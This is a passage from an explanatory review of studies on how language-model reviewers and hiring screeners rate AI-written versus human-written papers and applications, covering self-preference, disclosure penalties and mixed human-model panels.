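This is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks, because GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. A reviewer that gives every paper 6.5 will be 2.35 points too lenient on a paper that people rate 4.15, but only 1.38 points too lenient on one they rate 5.12. The extra leniency disappeared among accepted papers here too. In real AI-assisted reviews, the same difference was only 0.096 points, so people who use models evidently correct for much of it.

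Newer models separate good papers from bad ones better. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro review 300 papers from ICLR 2026. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave accepted papers a median rating of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4, the same as the human reviewers. Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. Human reviewers also rated papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters, with medians of 6.5 and 5.33, but none of the models did.

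*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues. It simulated a conference in which a model reviewed 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and 100 papers that models had written from the same keywords. The reviewing model played three reviewers, the authors replying to them and the area chair, and the simulated conference accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6.

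| | Average score | Wins in matched pairs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 5.94 | 26% | 49% |
| AI-written papers | 6.21 | 66% | 78% |

The average scores differed by only 0.28 points, but the acceptance rates differed by 29 percentage points. The averages lie on either side of the cut-off, so a small shift in scores moved many papers across it.

The AI-written papers didn't report real experiments. Li and colleagues had the writing model predict the results because running the experiments would have taken too long. Model reviewers accepted 78% of these papers. The invented results may have helped the scores, since the writing model could make them fit each paper's argument neatly.

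People judged 15 of the matched pairs and chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%. That supports the claim that the models' preference was mistaken, but the researchers had picked the pairs with the largest gaps in the model's scores. The reviewing model is most likely to have been wrong on those pairs, so people would probably disagree with it less across all 100 pairs.

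DeepSeek models did both the writing and the reviewing, so self-preference might have contributed, but GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also favoured the AI-written papers as reviewers. A further test suggests that style plays a part. When a model reworded 40% of the text in a set of human papers while keeping the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, which would be enough to get some rejected papers accepted.

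The same simulation let authors revise rejected papers using the model's reviews and resubmit them. The conference had accepted every AI-written paper after two rounds of revision, but 5% of the human-written papers were still rejected after five. Li and colleagues noticed that low-scoring human-written papers often dealt with risks, bias or limitations, and think the reviewing model gave them lower scores because of their critical tone. One of the repeatedly rejected papers had been accepted at the real ICLR 2024.

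The two sets of results can both be right because they come from different settings. Li and colleagues compared wholly AI-written papers with human ones, and no people took part in the reviewing. Sharma and colleagues mostly studied human research with some AI wording, reviewed by people who had some help. A conference that used only model reviewers and received many AI-written papers would have more reason to worry about the simulation's results than today's conferences do.

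### When authors disclose their AI use

In the studies above, the reviewers weren't told how much AI had contributed to a paper. From 2027, ICLR requires every submission to include a section on its use of AI, and a model that reviews the paper will normally read that section. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested in October and November 2026 whether the section changes the model's rating.

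The researchers took 150 real submissions to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the text of the AI-use section. Each paper appeared in up to nine versions. The baseline denied any AI use. Three versions disclosed AI assistance, one with writing, one with code and one with the research itself. According to the "agent" version, AI had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the main text, while the authors reviewed each step. Three more named the agent as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. According to the most extreme version, AI had done everything, including coming up with the ideas.

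Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews in total. Five were language models, two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and three from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon). The researchers asked each language model for a rating alone and, separately, for a written review followed by a rating. The sixth reviewer was Jev, a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Ratings ran from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept) in steps of two.

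No reviewer significantly penalised assistance. The average changes for writing, code and research help ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points, and none of the confidence intervals extended more than 0.21 points below the baseline. The experiment can't rule out a tiny penalty, but it makes a large one unlikely for these reviewers.

The next table shows how the ratings changed when AI had acted as a research agent or as the author.

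| Reviewer | Agent, rating alone | Agent, after a written review | AI author, rating alone | AI author, after a written review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Sonnet | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | | −2.42 | |

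All the penalties for an AI author were statistically significant, but for the research agent, only the penalties from Sonnet, Argon and Jev were. Haiku and Flash did not significantly penalize an unnamed agent, but both gave significantly lower ratings when the agent was named as ChatGPT and they were asked only for a rating.

Models usually applied a smaller penalty when they wrote a review before giving a rating. The penalty shrank most for Flash, which took 4.12 points off an AI-authored paper when asked for a rating alone and 0.51 after writing a review. A model that has just listed a paper's strengths and weaknesses may rely less on the disclosure, though the experiment didn't test why the penalty shrank.

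People in Raj and colleagues' experiments marked down a story by "a person using AI" as much as one by AI alone. The model reviewers distinguished more between degrees of AI involvement. This may be because the ICLR statements described what the AI had done and usually added that the authors took responsibility, whereas the story readers had to guess. Scientific papers also differ from stories, so the comparison doesn't show that models are fairer than people.

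It's debatable whether the penalty for a research agent is a bias. A reviewer might reasonably trust experiments less if an AI ran them, just as an editor might worry about a laboratory with a poor record. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the code and data more closely. These reviewers did no extra checking and gave a paper with identical contents a lower rating.

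The reply is a fair standard for good reviewing, but it doesn't quite settle the question. Reviewers who can't inspect the code still have to judge its reliability, and the disclosure might help them do so. To find out whether a penalty of 0.1 or 0.5 points is justified, someone would have to measure how often agent-run experiments contain errors that the paper doesn't reveal.

The wording of the disclosures is a bigger problem for the study. It used only one statement for each level of AI use, apart from the versions that named a model. The agent statement was blunter than most real disclosures, which tend to describe AI as having "assisted". The statement about an AI author was also the only disclosure of AI use that didn't mention the authors taking responsibility, so reviewers may have reacted partly to that omission.

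### From a lower rating to a rejection

A penalty matters to authors mainly if it gets their paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues estimated the effect on acceptance by simulating a conference in which a single AI reviewer rates all the papers and the conference accepts the top 27.4%, the acceptance rate at ICLR 2026.

In the simulation, every paper starts with a statement denying AI use. The researchers then switch one accepted paper to the agent statement, leave the others unchanged, and have that paper reviewed again to see whether it is still accepted. They repeat this for each accepted paper. Because AI reviewers are inconsistent, some papers would be rejected on a second review even if their statements stayed the same. The researchers therefore also have each accepted paper reviewed again with its original statement, and subtract the resulting rejections.

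When Sonnet gave only a rating, the agent statement raised its rejection rate for the accepted papers by 18 percentage points. When Sonnet wrote a review first, the increase was 10 points, which could be due to chance. For Argon, the increases were 16 and 8 points.

With Jev, the extra rejections came to either 13 or 77 points on the same reviews, depending on how the researchers turned its probabilities into a rating. They could use the most likely of the six ratings on the form, or the average of all six weighted by their probabilities, which can fall between two ratings.

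An invented example shows the difference:

| Statement | Weak accept (6) | Accept (8) | Strong accept (10) | Most likely rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 60% | 20% | 8 | 8.00 |
| AI agent | 32% | 58% | 10% | 8 | 7.56 |

The disclosure lowers the paper's weighted average rating by 0.44 points, but "Accept" remains the most likely rating, so the paper keeps its 8. In Jev's real results, the weighted average also fell by a mean of 0.44 points, and it dropped for 144 of the 150 papers.

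A difference of 0.44 points matters more when papers' scores are close together. Jev's averages took 111 different values, and many accepted papers were just above the cut-off, so a small drop put them below papers that had been rejected. In one run of the simulation, 33 of the 41 accepted papers lost their place when the conference used the average, but only 6 did when it used the most likely rating.

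The 77 points are hypothetical, because no current review form allows a rating of 7.56. But a conference that relied on an AI reviewer would have a reason to want such ratings. Jev's most likely rating was "weak accept" or better for 99% of the papers, which leaves many ties to break at random. The finer score would break some of those ties based on the reviewer's judgment, and would also make the outcome much more sensitive to the AI-use section.

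The simulation assumes that only one author discloses an agent. If every author disclosed one and every paper lost the same number of points, the ranking wouldn't change. But the penalty varied between papers, so some would still lose their places to others. Real conferences also combine several reviews and leave the decision to a person, which should reduce the effect of one AI reviewer.

### People who decide with model reviews in view

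There is little evidence on how human reviewers react to the same disclosures. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that changed only a paper's AI-use statement and measured people's ratings. The closest results they cite concern abstracts. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2026), Hazra and colleagues found that accept decisions didn't depend on whether AI had generated the abstract, but this result concerns the text rather than a label. Akpinar and colleagues (2026) told some machine-learning experts which abstracts were written by people, written by AI or edited by AI. These experts rated all three kinds higher than did experts who had to guess, and most often chose the AI-edited version.

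An abstract is a small part of a paper, and experts who use AI every day may be unusually relaxed about AI writing. Still, neither result suggests that researchers react to it as strongly as readers react to AI-written fiction.

AAAI-26 is the main example of people deciding on papers with access to a model's review. Its AI reviews were labelled as such and gave no scores. The senior committee members and area chairs who made the recommendations could read them alongside the human reviews. Biswas and colleagues surveyed the participants and received 5,834 responses.

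Reviewers and chairs agreed in only 13.8% of their responses that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and disagreed in 55.6%. Yet in nearly half of the responses, they agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. In about as many, they agreed that it had missed points a person would have noticed.

Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, despite the label. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points better on identifying technical errors and 0.38 points worse on getting hung up on minor issues. So people don't always rate work labeled as AI below human work, although the same reviews might have scored even higher without the label. Authors liked the AI reviews more than the committee did, perhaps because a review without a score was less of a threat to them.

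The survey can't show how much the AI reviews affected decisions. Every paper had one, so there was no comparison group, and people often misjudge what influenced them. The 13.8% is also based mostly on responses from ordinary reviewers, not the people who made the recommendations. Of the responses about AI reviews, 1,305 came from reviewers, 117 from senior committee members and only 12 from area chairs.

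ICML 2026 did have a comparison group. Kim and colleagues took the papers whose authors accepted either rule on AI use, randomly moved 1,686 of them to the ban, and left 15,191 under the looser rule.

| | Models banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

The rule made no detectable difference to scores or decisions. The researchers also randomly assigned some of the reviewers to different rules and compared the scores that reviewers under each rule gave the same paper. Across 940 papers, the scores differed by an average of 0.002 points, with a confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

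This doesn't rule out that models influence reviews, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Among the randomised reviewers, Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser rule. The rule therefore changed how about 13 reviews in 100 were written. If using a model raised a reviewer's score by 0.3 points, the two groups would differ by about 0.04 points on average, well within the experiment's margin of error. The leniency found at ICLR could therefore be equally present at ICML without showing up in this experiment.

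The experiment tested what reviewers were allowed to do, so it doesn't show how area chairs respond to a review they know a model wrote. It is still useful to organisers, because choosing between these two rules, as reviewers actually follow them, seems to make almost no difference to which papers are accepted.

Earlier data suggest that AI-assisted reviews may affect close decisions. Leysen and colleagues cite Russo and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 gave higher scores and that borderline papers with such reviews were more likely to be accepted. However, Sharma and colleagues found that human reviews matched the final decision 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.8% for AI-assisted reviews. Area chairs may have given AI-assisted reviews less weight, or they may have weighted all reviews equally and disagreed more often with the lenient ones.

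NeurIPS has planned an experiment that logs how reviewers given different instructions work with a model. Area chairs will assess the finished reviews without knowing which instructions the reviewer had. This should better measure how models affect review quality, but it isn't designed to test how a review labelled as model-written changes a decision.

Some area chairs also use models at the decision stage, to write metareviews. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, a paper with an AI-assisted metareview had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than a paper without one that had the same average rating, reviewer disagreement and research area. For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, that would raise the probability to about 55%.

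The area chairs don't seem to have been copying a model's decisions. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked for metareviews, it accepted 19.1%, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. The researchers suggest that area chairs may use models mainly for acceptances, which are easier to write, and explain rejections themselves. More lenient area chairs may also be more likely to use a model. Either pattern would produce the higher odds even if models changed no decisions.

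## What happens in hiring, where a model screens and a person decides?

In hiring, a model may read applications before a person does, whereas in peer review people and models often judge the same paper side by side. A screening model scores or ranks résumés and cover letters, which may be written with or without AI, and a recruiter reads those near the top and decides whom to interview. If the model prefers AI writing, some human-written applications never reach the recruiter, who might have liked them better.

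A screening model is appealing because employers can receive many applications quickly. On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, they get around 60 within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* The site launched a tool in April 2023 that drafts cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which covers 5 million letters in two job categories, found that 64.6% of eligible workers tried the tool and that they wrote 16.8% of all letters with it. Those figures exclude letters written with ChatGPT or other outside tools.

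*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports that in the same spring, about 60% of applicants to a teaching programme in Ghana submitted at least one answer that Pangram's detector flagged as AI-written. The detector flagged none of the essays from the year before ChatGPT. Use has probably grown since 2023.

Figures for employers are much less reliable. Researchers often cite a 2024 survey by the résumé website ResumeBuilder, whose headline was that seven in ten companies would use AI in hiring in 2025. That figure reflects companies' plans, and "using AI in hiring" could mean drafting job adverts. It is hard to find a reliable count of employers that let a model reject applications before a person has read them.

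### Do screening models prefer AI-written résumés?

The best-known test is *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang. They took 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written before language models were widely used. They changed only the summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Each of nine models read the rest of the résumé and wrote a new summary, then compared it with the human one and picked the stronger candidate.

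A model might pick its own summary because it is better written. Xu, Li and Jiang therefore estimated what it would pick if the two summaries were equally good on everything they could measure. In slightly simplified form, their equation is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* + differences in style + differences in content

Here *p* is the probability that the model picks its own summary. The style terms cover length, tone and word choice, and the content terms compare each summary with the rest of the résumé. If the summaries match on all of these, *p* depends only on *β*. For GPT-4o, *β* is 2.305, which means odds of about 10 to 1, so it would pick its own summary in 91% of pairs and the human one in 9%. The paper reports this 82-point gap as the bias.

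Six of the nine models had a bias of 67 to 82 points. Two smaller models had biases of 28 and 12 points, and the smallest had none. These figures come from a 2026 revision of the paper. The abstract published in October 2025 gave a range of 68% to 92%.

The design has a weakness that the equation may not fully fix. The judge saw only the two summaries, but the AI versions drew on the whole résumé. In one published example, the applicant's own summary is a request for a customer service job that mentions a friendly attitude. Most of the AI versions add a university degree, and most add fluency in a second language. A judge who sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer the one with more facts.

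A second test largely removes this problem. The researchers asked the models to polish the human summary without adding or removing information. Applying the paper's formula to its published coefficients gives a bias of 47 to 69 points for the same six models, so they would pick their own polished version in roughly 73% to 84% of pairs. This preference is smaller, but still very large for a change of wording.

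People also compared some of the original pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote each one. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B consistently picked their own summaries even when people preferred the human-written ones. Only nine people judged these pairs, 30 each, so their ratings are a useful check but not a precise measure of quality.

### Is it really self-preference?

The title calls the bias "self-preferencing", but the AI-written summary in these pairs was always written by the model judging them, so the same result could come from a general preference for AI writing.

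Comparisons between two AI-written summaries suggest that a general preference for AI writing explains most of the models' bias. After adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over LLaMA's by 15.5. LLaMA showed little preference either way, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the models only polished the human text, GPT-4o preferred both other models' versions to its own. This fits Żatuchin's reanalysis of the product, paper and film choices, which found a shared preference for AI writing and little extra preference for a model's own.

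For an applicant, this means that using AI at all probably matters more than guessing which model the employer uses.

### From a preference to a shortlist

Xu, Li and Jiang also simulated the screening stage. Each of five candidates entered twice, once with the human-written summary and once with one written by the screening model. The model chose four of the ten entries for interview, so a model with no preference would choose two of each kind on average. They ran the simulation 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. Their advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

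It isn't clear how many places that represents. If "60% more likely" has its ordinary meaning, the AI versions would get about 2.5 of the four places. But the paper also uses the phrase for gaps in percentage points, and a 60-point gap in shortlisting rates would give them 3.5.

Employers can reduce the bias with fairly simple changes. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé cut LLaMA's bias from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Using the majority vote of each large model and two small ones reduced the bias to between 23 and 30 points.

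The panel may be worse at picking good applicants. The small models have little bias towards their own writing, but that doesn't make them good judges of candidates, because choosing at random would also avoid that bias. Before adopting the panel, an employer would want to know whether it still picks the better applicants.

### When every applicant uses AI

If most applicants use AI, their choice of model might decide who gets ahead. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, using 11 writing models and nine screening models. For each of ten jobs, every writing model produced one cover letter for each of 50 candidates. The screening models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the letter alone, the CV alone, or both.

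The advantage depends on which model wrote the letter. When the screeners saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and Llama-3.1-8B's scored 0.53 below it. Adding the CV shrank the largest advantage to 0.12 points and changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.44 points above average to 0.05 below, and GPT-5-mini rose to joint first.

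Those differences are small compared with the effect of the candidates' qualifications. On the CV alone, the better-matched half scored 2.25 points higher than the rest.

Small differences can still move candidates across a cut-off. Pagan and colleagues had each screener rank the candidates by CV, then gave the top 25 candidates letters written by one model and the bottom 25 letters written by another. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the mismatch. About two more would have lost their places even if everyone had used the same model, because the letters and the noise in the scores reshuffle candidates near the cut-off.

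Some screeners favoured letters they had written even when they were also given the CV. The preference was largest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 0.22 points, and absent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Choosing a neutral screener is hard because a model's sensitivity to who wrote the letter can depend on what else it is given. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most sensitive to the choice of writer when given only letters, and the least sensitive when also given the CV.

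The screeners gave higher scores to letters that stayed close to the job advert and to letters that were easier to read. These and other measurable features predicted the scores almost exactly as well as knowing which model had written the letter. This is good evidence that the screeners respond to style, at least when they choose among AI-written letters.

Pagan and colleagues seem to overstate the disadvantage for poorer applicants. They infer it from the fact that the two models that wrote worst were small ones that run free on a laptop. But someone who can't pay for AI is more likely to open a free chatbot than to install Llama, and the experiment didn't compare free and paid versions of the same chatbot.

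They also argue that applicants who use no AI face a larger gap than any they measured. That may be right, but they tested no human-written letters, and the résumé experiment they cite showed the judge only the summaries. In their own experiment, showing the screener the CV removed almost three-quarters of the best writer's advantage. A screener that reads the whole résumé may therefore penalise human writing by much less than the reported 67 to 82 points.

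### Recruiters who don't know that AI helped

Applicants who get past the model must still convince a person. In a 2021 field experiment, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton gave randomly chosen job seekers on an online labour market a tool that suggested corrections to their résumés. Employers hired them more often than job seekers without the tool. But most of the job seekers weren't native English speakers, and the tool only corrected text they had already written. The experiment shows that clearer writing helps applicants, but it doesn't show that having AI write the application does.

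For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran an experiment with 137 students at two Dutch universities in spring 2024. Each student wrote a cover letter for a real entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT 3.5 and blocked it for the rest. Recruiters from the four firms then graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

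The recruiters rated the letters from the ChatGPT group more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, but were no more likely to want to interview the applicants. They cared most about motivation and clarity, while ChatGPT had mainly improved the standard parts, such as the introduction and conclusion. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help explaining their motivation, but it didn't significantly improve that part. It cut grammatical errors by 39% but also used longer words, so the letters seemed no clearer overall.

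With 137 applicants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on interviews. *Signaling in the Age of AI* did find suggestive evidence that Freelancer.com's letter-writing tool helped workers get callbacks. Still, a recruiter who doesn't know AI was used can prefer an AI-assisted letter without preferring the applicant. A screening model that ranks applicants by letter quality may not make that distinction.

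### Recruiters who know or suspect

In TopResume's *Where Employers Draw the Line on the Use of AI in Hiring*, 19.6% of 600 US hiring managers said in May 2025 that they would reject a candidate with an AI-generated résumé or cover letter. Surveys like this record what people say they would do, and recruiters can act on such a rule only if they recognise AI writing. The recruiters in the Dutch research did no better than chance at telling which letters came from students with access to ChatGPT.

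Abbas Nejad and colleagues also tested whether recruiters judge letters differently when they know which ones involved AI. They showed letters from the first experiment to 401 other recruiters. They told some recruiters which letters involved AI, and told the rest only that some did. On average, knowing made no difference to the ratings. But recruiters who knew gave higher ratings to the best letters written without AI, and were more likely to invite those applicants.

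Disclosure seems to have benefited excellent human writing in this experiment, with no general penalty for AI help. But both groups of recruiters knew that some letters involved AI, so those who saw no labels may already have marked down anything that looked suspicious. The experiment therefore measures the effect of knowing, rather than suspecting, that AI was used, which could be much smaller than the effect of learning about AI use for the first time.

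Recruiters have some reason to trust good writing less than they used to. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then asked employers and investors to judge how expert the writers were. ChatGPT improved the pitches but made them more alike, and the evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. The evaluators also wanted more evidence of costlier kinds, such as background checks.

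Their explanation is that AI makes ability harder to judge when it helps weak candidates more than strong ones. It should make ability easier to judge when strong candidates gain more. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and that evaluators got better at telling them apart. Always marking down AI-assisted applications would therefore be a mistake for at least some applicants.

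### Real applicants, graded by people and by GPT-4

The closest test of the whole sequence took place in the Ghanaian teaching programme, where 697 applicants each answered six essay questions. Graders scored every answer from 1 to 5, and applicants needed a total score of 18 to be invited to a day of interviews and practical exercises. Awuah and colleagues had both a person and GPT-4 grade every application and randomly assigned whose grades would count. In a third group, the person graded first, then saw GPT-4's grade and could change their own.

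GPT-4 and people both gave higher grades to answers classed as AI-written than to other answers, GPT-4 by 13% and people by 10%. GPT-4's grades were 0.67 points higher than people's for the other answers, and the gap was about 0.17 points wider for the AI-written ones. Because both graded the same answers, differences between applicants who used AI and those who didn't can't alone explain the wider gap. It could still reflect something that people noticed in the AI-written answers and GPT-4 missed.

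Human graders at first favoured AI writing about as much as GPT-4 did, but favoured it less as they read more applications. The grading rules didn't ask them to consider AI use. They seem to have learned to recognise AI writing and decided for themselves that it should count against an applicant.

### Did people follow the model?

When graders' first grade differed from GPT-4's, they changed it only 28.5% of the time, and often moved only part of the way to GPT-4's grade. They revised 62% of the time when GPT-4's grade was lower than theirs, but only 23% of the time when it was higher. They also overrode GPT-4 about 8 percentage points more often when the answer was AI-written. A written explanation of GPT-4's grade made them more willing to follow it, but only for answers that weren't AI-written.

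Graders had to enter their own grade before seeing the model's, which probably made them more reluctant to change theirs. A recruiter who opens a ranked list has no earlier opinion to defend, so they might defer to the model more. If they see only a shortlist, they can't override the model's rejections.

The three groups had very different results for applicants who had used AI throughout. The table gives the approximate share of all applicants who received an offer.

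| Who graded the application | Wholly AI-written | Other applications |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% | 21% |
| Person who saw GPT-4's grade | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4 alone | 43% | 37% |

When people made the choices and could see GPT-4's grades, applicants with wholly AI-written applications ended up with far fewer offers than the others. When GPT-4 decided alone, the AI-written group did slightly better than the others, but there were only about 60 such applications, so the difference could easily be chance.

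GPT-4 did better partly because it let more applicants through, 93% compared with 59% for people working alone, so it rejected fewer who would have done well on the day. But it also ranked applicants better. Among roughly the top 50 in each group, about 49% of GPT-4's choices received an offer, compared with 32% of people's.

Different people assessed the applicants on the day. They didn't know which group an applicant came from, and they didn't count the essay grades. GPT-4 had let nearly everyone through, so its row shows roughly how AI users compare with other applicants when there is hardly any screening. The AI users did no worse, which suggests the graders were wrong to mark them down, at least for this job.

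The result may not hold for an employer that can interview only five of 500 applicants. The model would have to reject nearly everyone, so a small preference for AI writing could matter a lot. The experiment also used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and today's models may grade differently.

### The missing experiment

Even this study doesn't track applications of known authorship through both stages. Applicants chose whether to use AI, and the researchers had to infer their choices with a detector. The final assessors judged interviews and exercises, so the offers don't show how a recruiter would treat an AI-written letter that a model had already approved.

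A direct test would randomly give the same candidate a human-written or an AI-written application, let a model choose a shortlist, and then have recruiters read the shortlisted applications, telling only some of them about any AI use. Two registered experiments cover parts of this. *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment* (AEA RCT Registry) describes an experiment that varies both whether AI helped with a cover letter and whether recruiters believe it did. This would separate the effect of the text on recruiters from the effect of the label, but the experiment has no screening model. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026) describes a trial with a planned 1,304 applicants, in which an AI screens applicants before recruiters do. The trial also follows the people hired and is due to run until the end of 2027, but it varies whether applicants get training in AI skills, not whether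 AI wrote their applications.

None of these experiments told a screening model that an applicant had used AI. Leysen and colleagues found that model reviewers didn't significantly penalise AI assistance with a scientific paper but did penalise AI authorship. It isn't known whether screening models treat disclosed AI use in a cover letter the same way, and Pagan and colleagues leave that question to future work.

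## Which preference decides when people and models judge together?

The answer depends on how much weight the models' judgments carry and on who sees the label. None of the experiments in peer review or hiring varied both, so the formula below combines their separate results using simple arithmetic. It is an illustration, not a finding from any study. Experiments on mixed groups of people and models provide a partial check on it, though most of them concern other kinds of judgment.

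### A formula for a mixed panel

Suppose models decide a share *w* of the cases and people decide the rest. As before, *t* is the AI-written text's lead over an even split in a blind test, and *l* is what a true AI label costs it, both in percentage points. Each now has two values, marked ₚ for people and ₘ for models. The AI-written text's share of the choices is:

- undisclosed: 50 + (1 − *w*)*t*ₚ + *wt*ₘ
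- disclosed: 50 + (1 − *w*)(*t*ₚ − *l*ₚ) + *w*(*t*ₘ − *l*ₘ)

If a shopping site sends 30% of its choices to a model and 70% to people, *w* is 0.3 and the shares combine in exactly this way, but they combine differently under a majority vote.

Giving models more of the judging helps disclosed AI work only if their extra preference for the text, *t*ₘ − *t*ₚ, is larger than their extra penalty for the label, *l*ₘ − *l*ₚ.

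### Two cases that point opposite ways

The product descriptions from Laurito and colleagues and the Queneau exercises from Haverals and Martin give opposite results. The table shows how often GPT-4's text would win as models do more of the judging.

| Weight on models | Products, no labels | Queneau, no labels | Queneau, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 55% | 48% |
| 25% | 49% | 54% | 43% |
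| 50% | 63% | 52% | 39% |
| 75% | 76% | 51% | 34% |
| 100% | 89% | 49% | 30% |

For products, the combined share is 36 + 53*w*, which reaches 50 when *w* is 14/53, or about 26%. A site that let models make more than that share of its choices would pick the AI description more often, even though people mostly preferred the human one.

That break-even weight is uncertain because one of the six human assistants could have moved the people's average by 10 points. If that average were 46%, the break-even weight would be 9%, and if it were 26%, the weight would be 38%.

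The result also depends on which model wrote the text. People and models both chose GPT-3.5's descriptions less often than GPT-4's, so models' choices would need 57% of the weight before GPT-3.5's descriptions were preferred overall. GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries have no break-even point, because people already chose them more than half the time.

With the Queneau exercises, giving models more weight increases the penalty. When the labels were correct, models chose GPT-4's versions 18 points less often than people did. About a third of that gap, 5.9 points, also appeared in the blind test, so labels don't explain it. The other 12.1 points arise because the label reduced how often models chose the AI versions by 19.6 points, compared with 7.5 for people.

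The cases differ in more than the label, because models' text effect was far above people's for products and slightly below it for style exercises.

Labels sometimes affect people more than models. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels swayed people's judgments of fallacies more than models'. If AI labels on products had the same effect, giving models more weight would both weaken the label penalty and strengthen the preference for AI text.

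### Do the two effects add?

The formula assumes that an AI text loses the same number of points from a label however good the text is. If so, the blind share should fall halfway between the open-label and swapped-label shares. For people judging the Queneau exercises, the halfway point is 54.7% and the blind share was 55.3%. For models, the halfway point is 47.0% and the blind share was 49.4%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

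The formula is more reliable for a large batch of work than for a single pair, because labels moved models' choices much less when the models clearly preferred one version. A text that wins only 10% of its pairs can't lose 19.6 points because of a label. The formula is least reliable when one text is much better than the other.

This affects predictions of how labels would change choices between product descriptions, which nobody has measured. If labels lowered the preference for GPT-4's descriptions by as many points as they did with Queneau, models would need 53% of the weight for those descriptions to win. If labels instead changed the odds by the same factor, which allows for the models' very strong preference, the break-even weight would be about 42%. In both cases, disclosure would greatly increase the weight models need, but they would still influence the result.

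A mixed panel on another topic behaves much as the formula predicts. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, had 18 models rate how likely news headlines were to be real, and compared their ratings with earlier ones from people. Both people and models found good news about white people more believable than good news about African Americans. For genuine headlines, the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.17 for groups of eight people and 0.24 for groups of eight models. For mixed groups it was 0.21, close to the 0.205 that the formula gives for an even mix.

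That agreement is nearly automatic because the groups averaged their answers, but it does show that mixing judges won't cancel a bias they share. Mixing people and models can help with product descriptions when AI authorship isn't disclosed, because they lean in opposite directions. It won't cancel the penalty for disclosed AI work, which both usually apply.

Abels and Lenaerts also tried weighting each judge separately for each type of headline, using weights learned from headlines with known answers. The mixed groups' bias then fell to 0.05, below both the people's 0.08 and the models' 0.14. An organisation could copy this method only if it could check which judges were right, which is easy for altered headlines but hard for short stories.

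### When the panel votes

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more models to a panel brings in few new opinions. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three sets of language-reasoning questions on which people often disagree. The whole panel reflected the spread of human opinion only as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human answers would, depending on the set. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that a panel of nine models contained only about two independent votes.

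Judges who vote as a bloc still have a lot of power in a majority vote. Suppose five judges choose between GPT-4's product description and the human one. The people vote independently, and the models always vote alike.

| Models among the five judges | AI text wins if one randomly chosen judge decides | AI text wins if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 25% |
| 1 | 47% | 42% |
| 2 | 57% | 66% |
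| 3 | 68% | 89% |

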